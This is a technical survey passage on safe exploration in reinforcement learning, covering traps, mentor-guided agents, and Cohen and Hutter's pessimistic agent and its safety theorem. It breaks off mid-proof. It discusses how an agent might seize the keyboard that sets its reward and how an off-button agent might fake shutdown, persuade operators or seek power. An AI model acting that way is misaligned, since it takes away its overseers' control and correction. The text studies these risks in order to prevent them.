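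Now let the event be the agent's own destruction. Either the agent is eventually destroyed, or it reaches a point after which it has no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because they think an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself. That is their judgement about capable agents and not part of the proof, which also allows for an agent that has made itself indestructible. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, because the theorem holds for any precise definition. It also holds for harm to other people, provided the agent's history would record it. But the theorem gives no time limit, so an agent could satisfy it and still run safely for longer than anyone would use it.

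### Which agents the theorem covers

The danger comes from requiring an agent to be eventually optimal in every computable environment, and an agent can meet this requirement without being optimistic. Cohen and colleagues discuss two agents besides Inq that are weakly optimal in this class. The Thompson sampling agent picks a world-model at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then picks again. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. None of the three agents chooses actions by their best plausible value, but all of them try everything, even in environments where the No Heaven Assumption is false.

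The result covers optimistic agents only if their model class is broad enough. For the proof to work, the class must contain a model in which the sixth press leads to heaven, another in which the seventh does, and so on without end. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent with a finite class eventually runs out of such models, so it doesn't have to keep testing every possibility forever, though it can still enter a trap.

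The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't in 2010 for the class of all computable environments, and Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key idea was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to the second action working immediately, so trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never work rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.456, less than the 0.5 from staying with the first action. The agent never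 tries again, even if the second action starts to work at step 101.

Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behavior, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. But it doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids traps. On the two-lever machine, a Bayesian agent that assigns probability $p$ to the good world values B at $0.9p$ and A at 0.6. It pulls B immediately if $p$ is above 2/3 and never if $p$ is below 2/3. Pulling A doesn't change $p$, so whether the agent enters the trap depends only on its prior.

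In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used the dogmatic prior to show how strongly AIXI can depend on its prior. For a small number $\varepsilon$, this prior gives a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, after rescaling, to an environment that punishes any departure from a chosen policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the weight is 91 percent, so AIXI expects a departure to be worth at most 0.09. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield a value above 0.1.

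Leike and Hutter proved that for every computable policy, even a reckless one, some prior makes AIXI's initial value nearly equal to that policy's in any environment. If the policy would enter a trap, AIXI with that prior does about as badly. A greedy Bayesian agent may avoid this outcome, but its designer cannot rely on that without a good reason to trust the prior.

### Learning about a trap from a mentor

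A mentor who knows which actions are safe can provide the evidence that the agent cannot safely collect. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can at any step let the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, choose the action. The agent then observes the choice and the result. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must choose an action that is optimal in the long run with probability above some $\varepsilon$. A mentor that meets these conditions can still choose poorly. For example, in a bandit with no traps, a mentor that chooses at random is good enough.

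The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment works and how the mentor behaves in it. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and tries to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes each action only if the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. Otherwise, it lets the mentor choose.

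Suppose the mentor on the two-lever machine pulls B one time in ten in the good world and never in the trap world. An agent that would otherwise pull B delegates to the mentor, because it cannot yet rule out the trap. If the mentor pulls B even once, the agent can conclude that B is safe. If the mentor pulls A 50 times in a row, the odds of the good world fall to $0.9^{50}$ of their previous value, or about half a percent. The agent can then discard the good world without ever pulling B. It may, with small probability, discard the true world by bad luck, and the regret bound accounts for this.

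With $N$ hypotheses, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the agent's regret, scaled to the range of a single reward, is below

$$C\left(N^{6}\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\bar{t}$ measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do. The number of delegations grows on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, increases from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations rises by about the same factor. The bound compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap. However, the bound requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and doubling the number of hypotheses nearly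 triples the bound. The designer must also set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge which situations are similar enough for the mentor's earlier advice to apply. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem in a setting where the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding it for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the actions the mentor chooses when asked.

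They assume "local generalization". Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ the mentor's choice there. Then for some constant $L$ and any other situation $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

In other words, advice from a similar situation is almost as good as advice about the present one.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. They divide a line of situations into many short sections and let the safe action vary independently from one section to the next. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread over 10,000 sections and asks for help 1,000 times. It has to guess between two actions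 in at least 90 percent of the sections. If $L = 1$, each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated in any one region. Both dimensions measure how flexible a class is. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. This learning limits the number of wrong actions. To limit the harm from each one, the agent follows a candidate's proposal only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar enough situation.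 Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time.

For $n$-dimensional situations, the expected regret over $T$ steps is at most of the order of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the number of queries is at most of the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Both the regret and the share of steps with a query therefore go to zero as $T$ grows, although the bounds shrink slowly when $n$ is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps are a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries in one dimension, and a regret of 0.52 and 720,000 queries in ten.

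An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to reward in Markov decision processes that have traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and then follows its own trajectory, so if the agent enters a trap, its regret includes all the reward the mentor collects afterwards. An action that differs slightly from the mentor's advice slightly changes the probabilities of the next state, which can affect the rewards of up to $T$ later steps. The regret in reward is therefore at most about $T$ times the regret in the catastrophe problem. For an improved version of the algorithm, the regret in reward is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\log T$, and the number of queries has the same order without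 the logarithm.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. No one knows how to build one. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor always pulls A in the good world, an agent that does the same has no regret and never finds out about B.

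Sometimes there is no mentor, but the agent can safely do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or act on an existing policy, for a reward of at most 1 but with no lower limit. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, any algorithm that always acts on the first round can have infinite expected regret. UCB1 has this flaw because it starts by pulling every arm once. Liaw and Plaut propose an agent that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. With a fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret goes to zero. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, because there is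 nowhere safe to begin learning.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that needs neither a measure of similarity nor a finite list of hypotheses. It considers every environment with computable probabilities and lets a mentor do all its exploring. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The theorem gives no rate for either result. It compares Mentee's policy with the mentor's from Mentee's current position, so the theorem would still hold if Mentee were in a trap.

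In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, a practical approximation of Mentee earned more reward than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The three agents that explored on their own kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. When it isn't deferring, it acts greedily on its average beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong generalization could then still lead it to destruction.

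## Pessimism over a set of plausible world-models

Mentee plans for the average of its beliefs whenever it acts for itself. Cohen and Hutter's agent also leaves exploration to a mentor, but it plans for the worst case. Matthias Heger had already proposed in 1994 that an agent in a known MDP should maximize its worst possible return, and Chris Gaskett later found in experiments that this much pessimism did more harm than good. Other researchers restricted the worst case to a margin of error around estimated transition probabilities. Cohen and Hutter object that the margin has to hold in every state, so someone must already have observed the failures that the agent is supposed to avoid. Their agent starts from a countable class of world-models, with no Markov or ergodicity assumption, and takes the worst case only over the models that its history makes plausible.

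### How the agent acts

At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight. Starting from the top, it adds models to a set until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, which the designer chooses between 0 and 1. It then follows $\pi^{\beta}$, the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models in that set.

If the four most probable models have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, an agent with $\beta = 0.75$ keeps the first two, and an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps all four. Raising $\beta$ can only add models, so it can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it. With $\beta$ close to 0, the agent keeps only the most probable model and evaluates every policy under it.

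On the two-lever machine, lever A gives 0.6, and lever B either gives 0.9 or breaks the machine for good. Suppose the agent gives the good world a weight of 0.7 and the trap world 0.3. A greedy Bayesian agent values B at 0.63 and pulls it. An agent with $\beta = 0.6$ keeps only the good world, so it also pulls B. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps both worlds, so the worst-case value of B is 0 and the agent pulls A.

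This agent would never find out about B by itself. To decide when to ask the mentor, it also keeps a countable class of mentor-models, each of which is a policy that the mentor might be following. It updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It samples one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior weights.
2. It calculates $X$, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
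3. It calculates $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a random positive number $Z$, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
5. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

The agent is therefore more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better. If $Z$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15 percent of the time when the sampled advantage $X - Y$ is 0.3.

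Suppose the agent on the two-lever machine considers two mentor-models equally likely, one that always pulls A and one that always pulls B. It samples the good world together with the B-pulling mentor 35 percent of the time. Only this pair has an advantage over pulling A, of 0.3, so the agent asks on about 5 percent of steps. If the mentor pulls B and gets 0.9, that rules out the trap world, and the agent pulls B from then on without asking again. If the mentor pulls A, the agent learns that this mentor always pulls A, so it stops asking and keeps pulling A.

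In the second case, the trap world keeps its weight of 0.3. The agent updates its beliefs about the world and about the mentor separately, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it does not treat the mentor's choice as a sign of danger. It avoids B only because the trap remains plausible.

The condition $Y = 0$ holds when, for every policy, some plausible world-model predicts no reward. This is likely early on, when the agent has little data and a large model class. All policies then have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, and the mentor decides. To ensure that this eventually stops, Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive number. Experience then keeps refuting models in which the reward is about to stop, and with probability 1 the condition holds only finitely many times.

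### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $\theta_t$ the probability that the agent asks at step $t$. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_t)\right] \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_t \to 0.$$

The value of the agent's own policy is eventually at least as high as that of the mentor's, and the agent asks the mentor less and less often. Both results hold for any $\beta$ below 1.

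The proof first has to show that planning for the worst of the top models does not leave the agent permanently underestimating its own policy. It uses a lemma from *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009), which compares the probability that any given model assigned to the data so far with the probability that the true model assigned. With probability 1, either the ratio of the first to the second falls to zero, or the two models eventually agree on the probability of every future event, however distant. This is easy to see for deterministic models, because a single wrong prediction eliminates a model.

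Each false model either merges with the truth or loses its weight. With infinitely many models, weight might keep shifting forever to new ones that have not yet failed. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of the posterior weights sum to 1. From some point on, every model in the agent's set comes from a fixed finite list of models that keep some weight and therefore merge with the truth. The set may keep changing, but even its most pessimistic member eventually predicts the agent's future accurately.

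The models' predictions converge only along the path that the agent follows, including the steps on which the mentor acts. Their predictions about lever B may still differ if nobody ever pulls it. Hutter therefore warns that his convergence result is weaker than it may appear, since an agent that maximizes its estimated value often fails to explore properly.

The query rule fills this gap, as a proof by contradiction shows. Suppose the mentor's policy is better than the agent's by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The true world-model and the true mentor-model both keep some weight forever, so at each of these steps the agent has at least some fixed chance of sampling both and querying the mentor. The mentor therefore has at least some fixed chance of acting for $k$ steps in a row, and the agent's top models must come to predict what those $k$ steps lead to. If the mentor's advantage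 came from rewards in those steps, it would appear in the agent's worst-case calculation, and the agent would adopt the same plan. So for every $k$, the advantage must come from rewards more than $k$ steps away. But such rewards contribute at most $\gamma^k$ to the value, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, so no fixed margin can last. As the advantage vanishes, the chance of a query also goes to zero, because $Z$ is always positive.

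Neither result comes with a time bound. Hutter shows by example why predictions about an unlimited future converge at no guaranteed rate. If one model predicts ones forever and another predicts $n$ ones followed by zeros, the first $n$ observations cannot distinguish them, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large. Ebtekar and Cohen list the missing rates among the weaknesses of the 2020 agent, along with its complicated design and its restriction to a single mentor. The comparison also starts from the agent's current position, as it does for Mentee, so it excludes any loss from earlier mistakes.

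### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns events. An event $E$ is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the agent's history, including the action just taken, is in that set. "The agent has pulled lever B" and "the agent has just done something that will probably start a fire within a year" are both events, although checking for the second takes far more computation. An event is unprecedented if it has never happened.

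Cohen and Hutter's proof pairs the true world-model $\mu$ with a twin, $\mu_E$, that makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The proof shows in four steps that the twin deters the agent from causing $E$.

1. **The twin is in the model class.** Cohen and Hutter assume that the class holds every world-model that a program can generate within certain limits on time and memory. A program for the twin runs $\mu$ and also checks for $E$ after every action, so the check must be cheap enough to fit within the limits. If the class allows computing time of the order of $t^3$ for the first $t$ steps, the check at step $t$ may take time of the order of $t^2$.
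2. **The data cannot separate the twins.** Until $E$ happens, their predictions are identical, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$ of the true model's weight, where $w$ is the prior.
3. **A twin with enough weight stays in the agent's set.** The models outside the set have a total weight below $1-\beta$. If the twin's weight is above $1-\beta$, it must be inside.
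4. **Causing $E$ is then worth zero.** The worst-case value of a policy cannot be higher than its value in the twin, and the twin predicts no reward after $E$. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, $Y = 0$ and the mentor chooses.

The agent can therefore be the first to cause $E$ only if the twin's weight falls to $1-\beta$ or below. Since the ratio of the two weights is fixed, the true model's weight must then fall to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. This can happen if chance events make false models look better for a while.

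A standard inequality limits the probability of such bad luck. The reciprocal of the true model's weight behaves like the price of a fair bet, in that its expected value at the next step equals its present value. If the price had more than a $1/c$ chance of ever rising to $c$ times its starting level, a gambler could make a profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that level. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its prior is therefore at most $1/c$. Setting $c = c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ gives the theorem:

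$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The numerator, $1-\beta$, is the share of the agent's beliefs that it may ignore. In the denominator, $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model, and $c_E$ is the ratio of the twin's prior weight to that of the true model. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, and describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, $c_E$ is about one in a million. The product of the two terms is the twin's prior weight, so the bound on the probability of failure is the weight that the agent may ignore divided by the weight it originally gave to the twin.

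This can require a $\beta$ extremely close to 1. Suppose that $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $c_E$ is one in a million, so the twin starts with a weight of one in a billion. To keep the probability of failure below 1 percent, $1-\beta$ must be at most $10^{-11}$. With $\beta = 0.99$, the theorem guarantees nothing. Such a high $\beta$ reduces capability, as discussed in a later section.

Training can make the requirement less extreme. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the agent's posterior as its new prior. If this raises the weight of the true model to 0.2, the same guarantee needs a $1-\beta$ of $2\times10^{-9}$. The fraction $c_E$ stays the same however long the training lasts, provided that $E$ does not happen. The protection depends on this, because it prevents uneventful experience from making the agent confident that $E$ is harmless. Ebtekar and Cohen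 consider the term $w(\mu)$ another weakness because it makes the guarantee looser in more complex environments.

The designers only have to choose a model class and a $\beta$ that allow for events of $E$'s complexity, without having to define $E$ or even think of it. The proof also covers many events at once. If the true model's weight never falls too far, the twins for all sufficiently simple events stay in the agent's set, so the probability of failure does not add up across events.

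If the mentor causes $E$ and a positive reward follows, this refutes the twin, and the agent may then cause $E$ too. Cohen and Hutter call their result the "Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem" for this reason. In one corollary, $E$ is any action that the mentor has no chance of choosing. If a program can check for such actions within the limits, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1. Another corollary covers plans that use $E$ only as a means to something else, such as gaining access to a bank account to earn more reward later. With the same probability as in the theorem, no policy that is about to cause an unprecedented $E$ has a positive worst-case value, so the agent gains nothing by using $E$ as a step.

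### A mentor who flips a coin

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether an agent that respects every precedent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approached 1, and found a counterexample. In it, the agent has two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin, and so earns 0.75 on average.

By the first performance result, the value of the agent's policy must eventually be at least about 0.75 at every step. This is impossible if heads never gain a majority after some tails. The best such sequence alternates, beginning with tails, and its value is

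$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

or about 0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9. Every tails must therefore be followed, within a limited number of steps, by enough heads to outnumber the tails. For this discount factor, the proof implies that heads make up at least 51 percent of actions in the long run. The true share may be much higher, because the proof uses little about the agent beyond the fact that it matches its mentor.

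If the mentor chose every action, an observer watching the actions for a small bias towards heads would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99 percent certain of one. With the agent, the observer becomes that certain with probability 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter suggest that this may be welcome, since heads is plainly the better action and the mentor wastes half its choices.

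The observer becoming certain is also an unprecedented event and is easy to compute, so the safety theorem applies to it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent is almost never the first to cause this event. Since the event is certain to happen, one of the mentor's coin flips must almost always cause it. Until then, the agent has to play enough tails to keep the observer in doubt, which lowers the agent's reward and gives it a reason to keep asking the mentor.

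The example shows that the theorem protects against events that the mentor would *never* cause. If the mentor alone would cause an event only rarely, the agent and the mentor together may still make it certain. Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), states the result with this restriction, for a novel event "that a mentor would never cause". It also develops a pessimistic imitation learner that gives some protection against rare events. An upper bound on an event's probability when the demonstrator acts implies an upper bound when the imitator acts instead.

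The theorems do not establish whether the agent would beat a human mentor at harder tasks. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern that is 99 percent likely to be real given its observations, and that people very often overlook such patterns. However, the safety theorem required far more pessimism than 99 percent in the example above.

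### Two explanations of the same reward

Cohen and Hutter also use pessimism to address the worry that a capable agent will seize control of its own reward. Suppose operators in an office judge the agent's work and type its reward on a keyboard. The agent may consider one world-model in which the reward is whatever number someone types on that keyboard, and another in which the reward is how satisfied the operators are. Both models fit the data as long as the operators report their satisfaction honestly.

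They predict different outcomes if the agent takes over the keyboard. Suppose ordinary good work has a value of 0.8 in both models, while a takeover has a value of 1 in the keyboard model and 0.1 in the satisfaction model. If the agent gives the keyboard model a weight of 0.8 and the satisfaction model a weight of 0.2, a takeover is worth 0.82 on average, so a greedy Bayesian agent attempts it. Even an agent that gave the keyboard model less weight might gain by experimenting with a takeover, since the result would show which model was right. If a pessimistic agent keeps both models, it values a takeover at no more than 0.1, so it continues to do good work.

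Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and inconclusive. They recommend taking the worrying half, in which the agent seeks control of the keyboard, more seriously than the reassuring half. The reassuring half depends on the satisfaction model having enough weight to stay in the agent's set, which nobody has proved. Whenever an operator types a score that does not reflect their real opinion, the keyboard model predicts the reward better and the satisfaction model loses weight.

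The safety theorem does not depend on the satisfaction model. Taking over the keyboard is an unprecedented event, so the true model has a twin that predicts no reward after it, and operators' typing errors do not lower the twin's weight relative to the true model's. But the twin may start with a weight of one in a billion, whereas the satisfaction model in the example has a weight of 0.2. The informal argument may therefore work at a much lower $\beta$ than the theorem requires.

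### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume that the true environment is in the model class. If it is not, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Hutter argues that the method he studies, which selects the single best model, also requires the truth to be at least close to one of the models, although people often claim that it works even when the truth is not among them. Cohen and Hutter regard the assumption as harmless if the class contains every environment that a program can approximate. If the class is limited by time and memory, the true environment must fit within those limits too. Larger classes also change how much protection a given $\beta$ provides, as a later section explains.

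For the agent to match the mentor, the mentor's policy must be in the class of mentor-models. The safety theorem does not require a safe mentor, because it only rules out the agent being the first to cause $E$. To conclude that $E$ never happens, the designer must trust the mentor never to cause it, even in situations that the agent's earlier actions created.

The agent also needs unlimited computing power. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates its choices by examining every possible history up to a planning horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps, and the algorithm must examine about $5\times10^{39}$ histories for each decision. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple.

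A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, proposes replacing this search with training. An adversary network learns a world-model that must predict the data almost as well as the best model available, but within that limit the adversary is trained to give the agent low rewards. The agent then practises in this world-model. Allowing the adversary more prediction error makes the agent more pessimistic, so this allowance has the same role as $\beta$.

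Suppose the training data contain many lies, all of them punished. The most likely world-model may be one in which only lies that people recognize are punished. But a model in which every lie is punished fits the same data, and the adversary can choose that one. The agent can then try subtle lies in that world and find that they are always punished. The same argument applies to tampering with feedback.

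The post reports no experiments with this method. The theorem's minimum covers every plausible model, including the twin, but a trained adversary finds only the models its training happens to reach. If it misses the one that penalizes a particular disaster, the agent has no reason to avoid that disaster.

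## Pessimism built into the range of possible rewards

The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in April 2026, maximizes expected value over a Bayesian average, as AIXI does, rather than searching for the worst plausible world. Its caution comes from its prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes world-models in which a reward can be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses.

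Suppose $L$ is 999 and lever A has given a reward of 0.6 for so long that the agent is practically certain it will continue to do so. The agent has never pulled lever B. It expects B to give 0.9 on every pull, but assigns probability $p$ to the first pull causing a reward of −999 on every step from then on. B is then worth $0.9(1-p)-999p$, which falls below 0.6 once $p$ exceeds 0.03 percent. If the worst possible reward were 0, the agent would pull B unless $p$ exceeded 33 percent.

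The agent becomes cautious in this way only after it has done well for a while. At first it has no evidence about any action, so the risk of a large loss gives it little reason to prefer one to another. Each ordinary reward is evidence against models in which familiar actions lead to a large loss, but not against models in which only an untried action does, because those models predicted the same reward. After a long run of high rewards, the agent can gain at most a fraction of a unit from an untried action and could lose almost a thousand.

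### The algorithm

By default, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value under $\xi$, the weighted average of its world-models. Two conditions override this default:

- If the highest value that the agent can expect, $V^*_\xi(h)$, is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
- At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. Ebtekar and Cohen call this a rollout.

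Rollouts become rarer and longer over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance of starting a rollout is 10 percent at step 1,000, and each rollout lasts about 115 steps. At step one million, the chance is 1 percent and a rollout lasts about 230 steps, so the agent acts for itself for only about 100 steps on average between rollouts. By step one trillion, it acts for itself for about 10,000 steps between rollouts of about 460 steps.

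The first condition is the safety trigger. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to a reward of $-L$ on every step from now on, whatever it does. At best, all its other models promise the maximum reward of 1, so

$$V^*_\xi(h) \le (1-p) - Lp = 1-(L+1)p.$$

The right-hand side reaches −1 when $p = 2/(L+1)$, so with $L = 999$, a 0.2 percent probability of permanent loss is enough for the agent to call a mentor, however good its other prospects are. If the other models predict 0.6 instead of 1, about 0.16 percent is enough. In the lever example, the agent rejects B without a mentor's help because A is a safe alternative. The trigger is meant for situations where every available action looks dangerous.

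When the agent calculates $V^*_\xi$, it assumes that it will choose all its future actions itself, ignoring overrides. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older proposal for agents with an off button, in which the agent plans as if the button did nothing and so has no reason to protect it. Such an agent may still learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent if the button failed. The agent would then have a reason to pretend to shut down when someone pressed the button. Pretending could reduce its reward, so it might use persuasion or seek power to avoid having to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but have not proved, that their agent would be more robust, because its own forecast triggers the override and a mentor can step in when something unexpected goes wrong.

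### How often the safety trigger holds

Real rewards are never negative, so a forecast of −1 is always a mistake, and a Bayesian agent can make only a limited number of these mistakes. Suppose the agent gives probability $\alpha$ to a negative next reward. A predictor that ruled out negative rewards but otherwise matched the agent would have given the actual reward a probability $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as high. On average, no predictor can do better than the true model $\mu$. The probability $\mu$ gives to the observed rewards is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times the probability the agent gives them, because the agent's average includes $\mu$ with prior weight $w(\mu)$. The expected sum of the $\alpha$'s over the agent's life is therefore at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, or about 6.9 if $w(\mu)$ is 0.001.

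A forecast of −1 also depends on rewards further ahead. For the forecast to fall that low, the probabilities of negative future rewards, weighted by the discount factor, must add up to at least $1/L$. Counting all future steps multiplies the agent's lifetime total by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of steps with } V^*_\xi \le -1\right] \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

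With $L = 999$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 690,000 steps, however long the agent runs.

Some world-models stop predicting rewards at some point. AIXI and its relatives cannot exclude these models, because no algorithm can identify the programs that keep producing predictions forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses what value an agent should assign when the predictions stop. One interpretation is that the agent dies, which is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. The paper cites earlier work in which agents with only negative rewards become suicidal under this interpretation, since 0 is the best they can get. The Golden Handcuffs agent could have the same incentive whenever its forecast lies between −1 and 0.

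Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat the gap as total ignorance about what comes next. An agent that assumes the worst would then fill the gap with the lowest reward in its range, which is 0 for ordinary AIXI and $-L$ here, so it would have no incentive to end the rewards. The bound on deferrals holds in both cases because Ebtekar and Cohen count missing rewards together with negative ones.

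### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem uses a measure of how easy it is to single out the present moment. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain this measure using directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the $N$th exit" requires about $\log_2 N$ bits to specify $N$. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver would have to know what lies ahead.

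The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly at its end, without reading further. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the concept as "time complexity" in *Universal probability-free prediction*, where they treated a law of nature as a rule that picks out the moment when observations refute it.

The first occurrence of a simple event always has low stopping complexity. If a program of $K(E)$ bits can check whether event $E$ has just happened, then a program that halts the first time $E$ happens is only a fixed number of bits longer. A program that halts at the thousandth occurrence must also specify the number 1,000, so an event gradually becomes less remarkable as it repeats. Moments with low stopping complexity are also scarce. Andreev and colleagues show that fewer than $2^n$ moments in any one history have a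 stopping complexity below $n$ bits, so fewer than 1,024 are below 10 bits.

A program can also single out a moment by counting steps. "Halt after step one trillion" is short because the number is round, even if nothing unusual happens at that step. Stopping complexity therefore measures how easy a moment is to describe, which may have nothing to do with danger.

### The safety theorem

Ebtekar and Cohen work with the stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$, the chance that a program made of random bits halts at exactly the history $h$. A program of $k$ bits contributes $2^{-k}$ to this chance, so low stopping complexity means a high stopping probability. Their theorem provides a constant $c$ such that

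$$M_{\text{stop}}(h) \ge \frac{c}{L+1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^*_\xi(h) \le -1.$$

In other words, a mentor takes over at every moment that is easy enough to single out. The proof extends the twin-model argument of Cohen and Hutter from the true world-model to all of the agent's models at once:

1. Take any world-model that fits the history, and any program $q$ that halts at exactly this point. Combine them into a new world-model that makes the original's predictions while $q$ is reading, and predicts $-L$ forever once $q$ halts.
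2. The combined program contains the bits of both parts and a fixed number $b$ of extra instructions. Its prior weight is therefore the original's weight multiplied by $2^{-b}$ and by the contribution of $q$ to the stopping probability.
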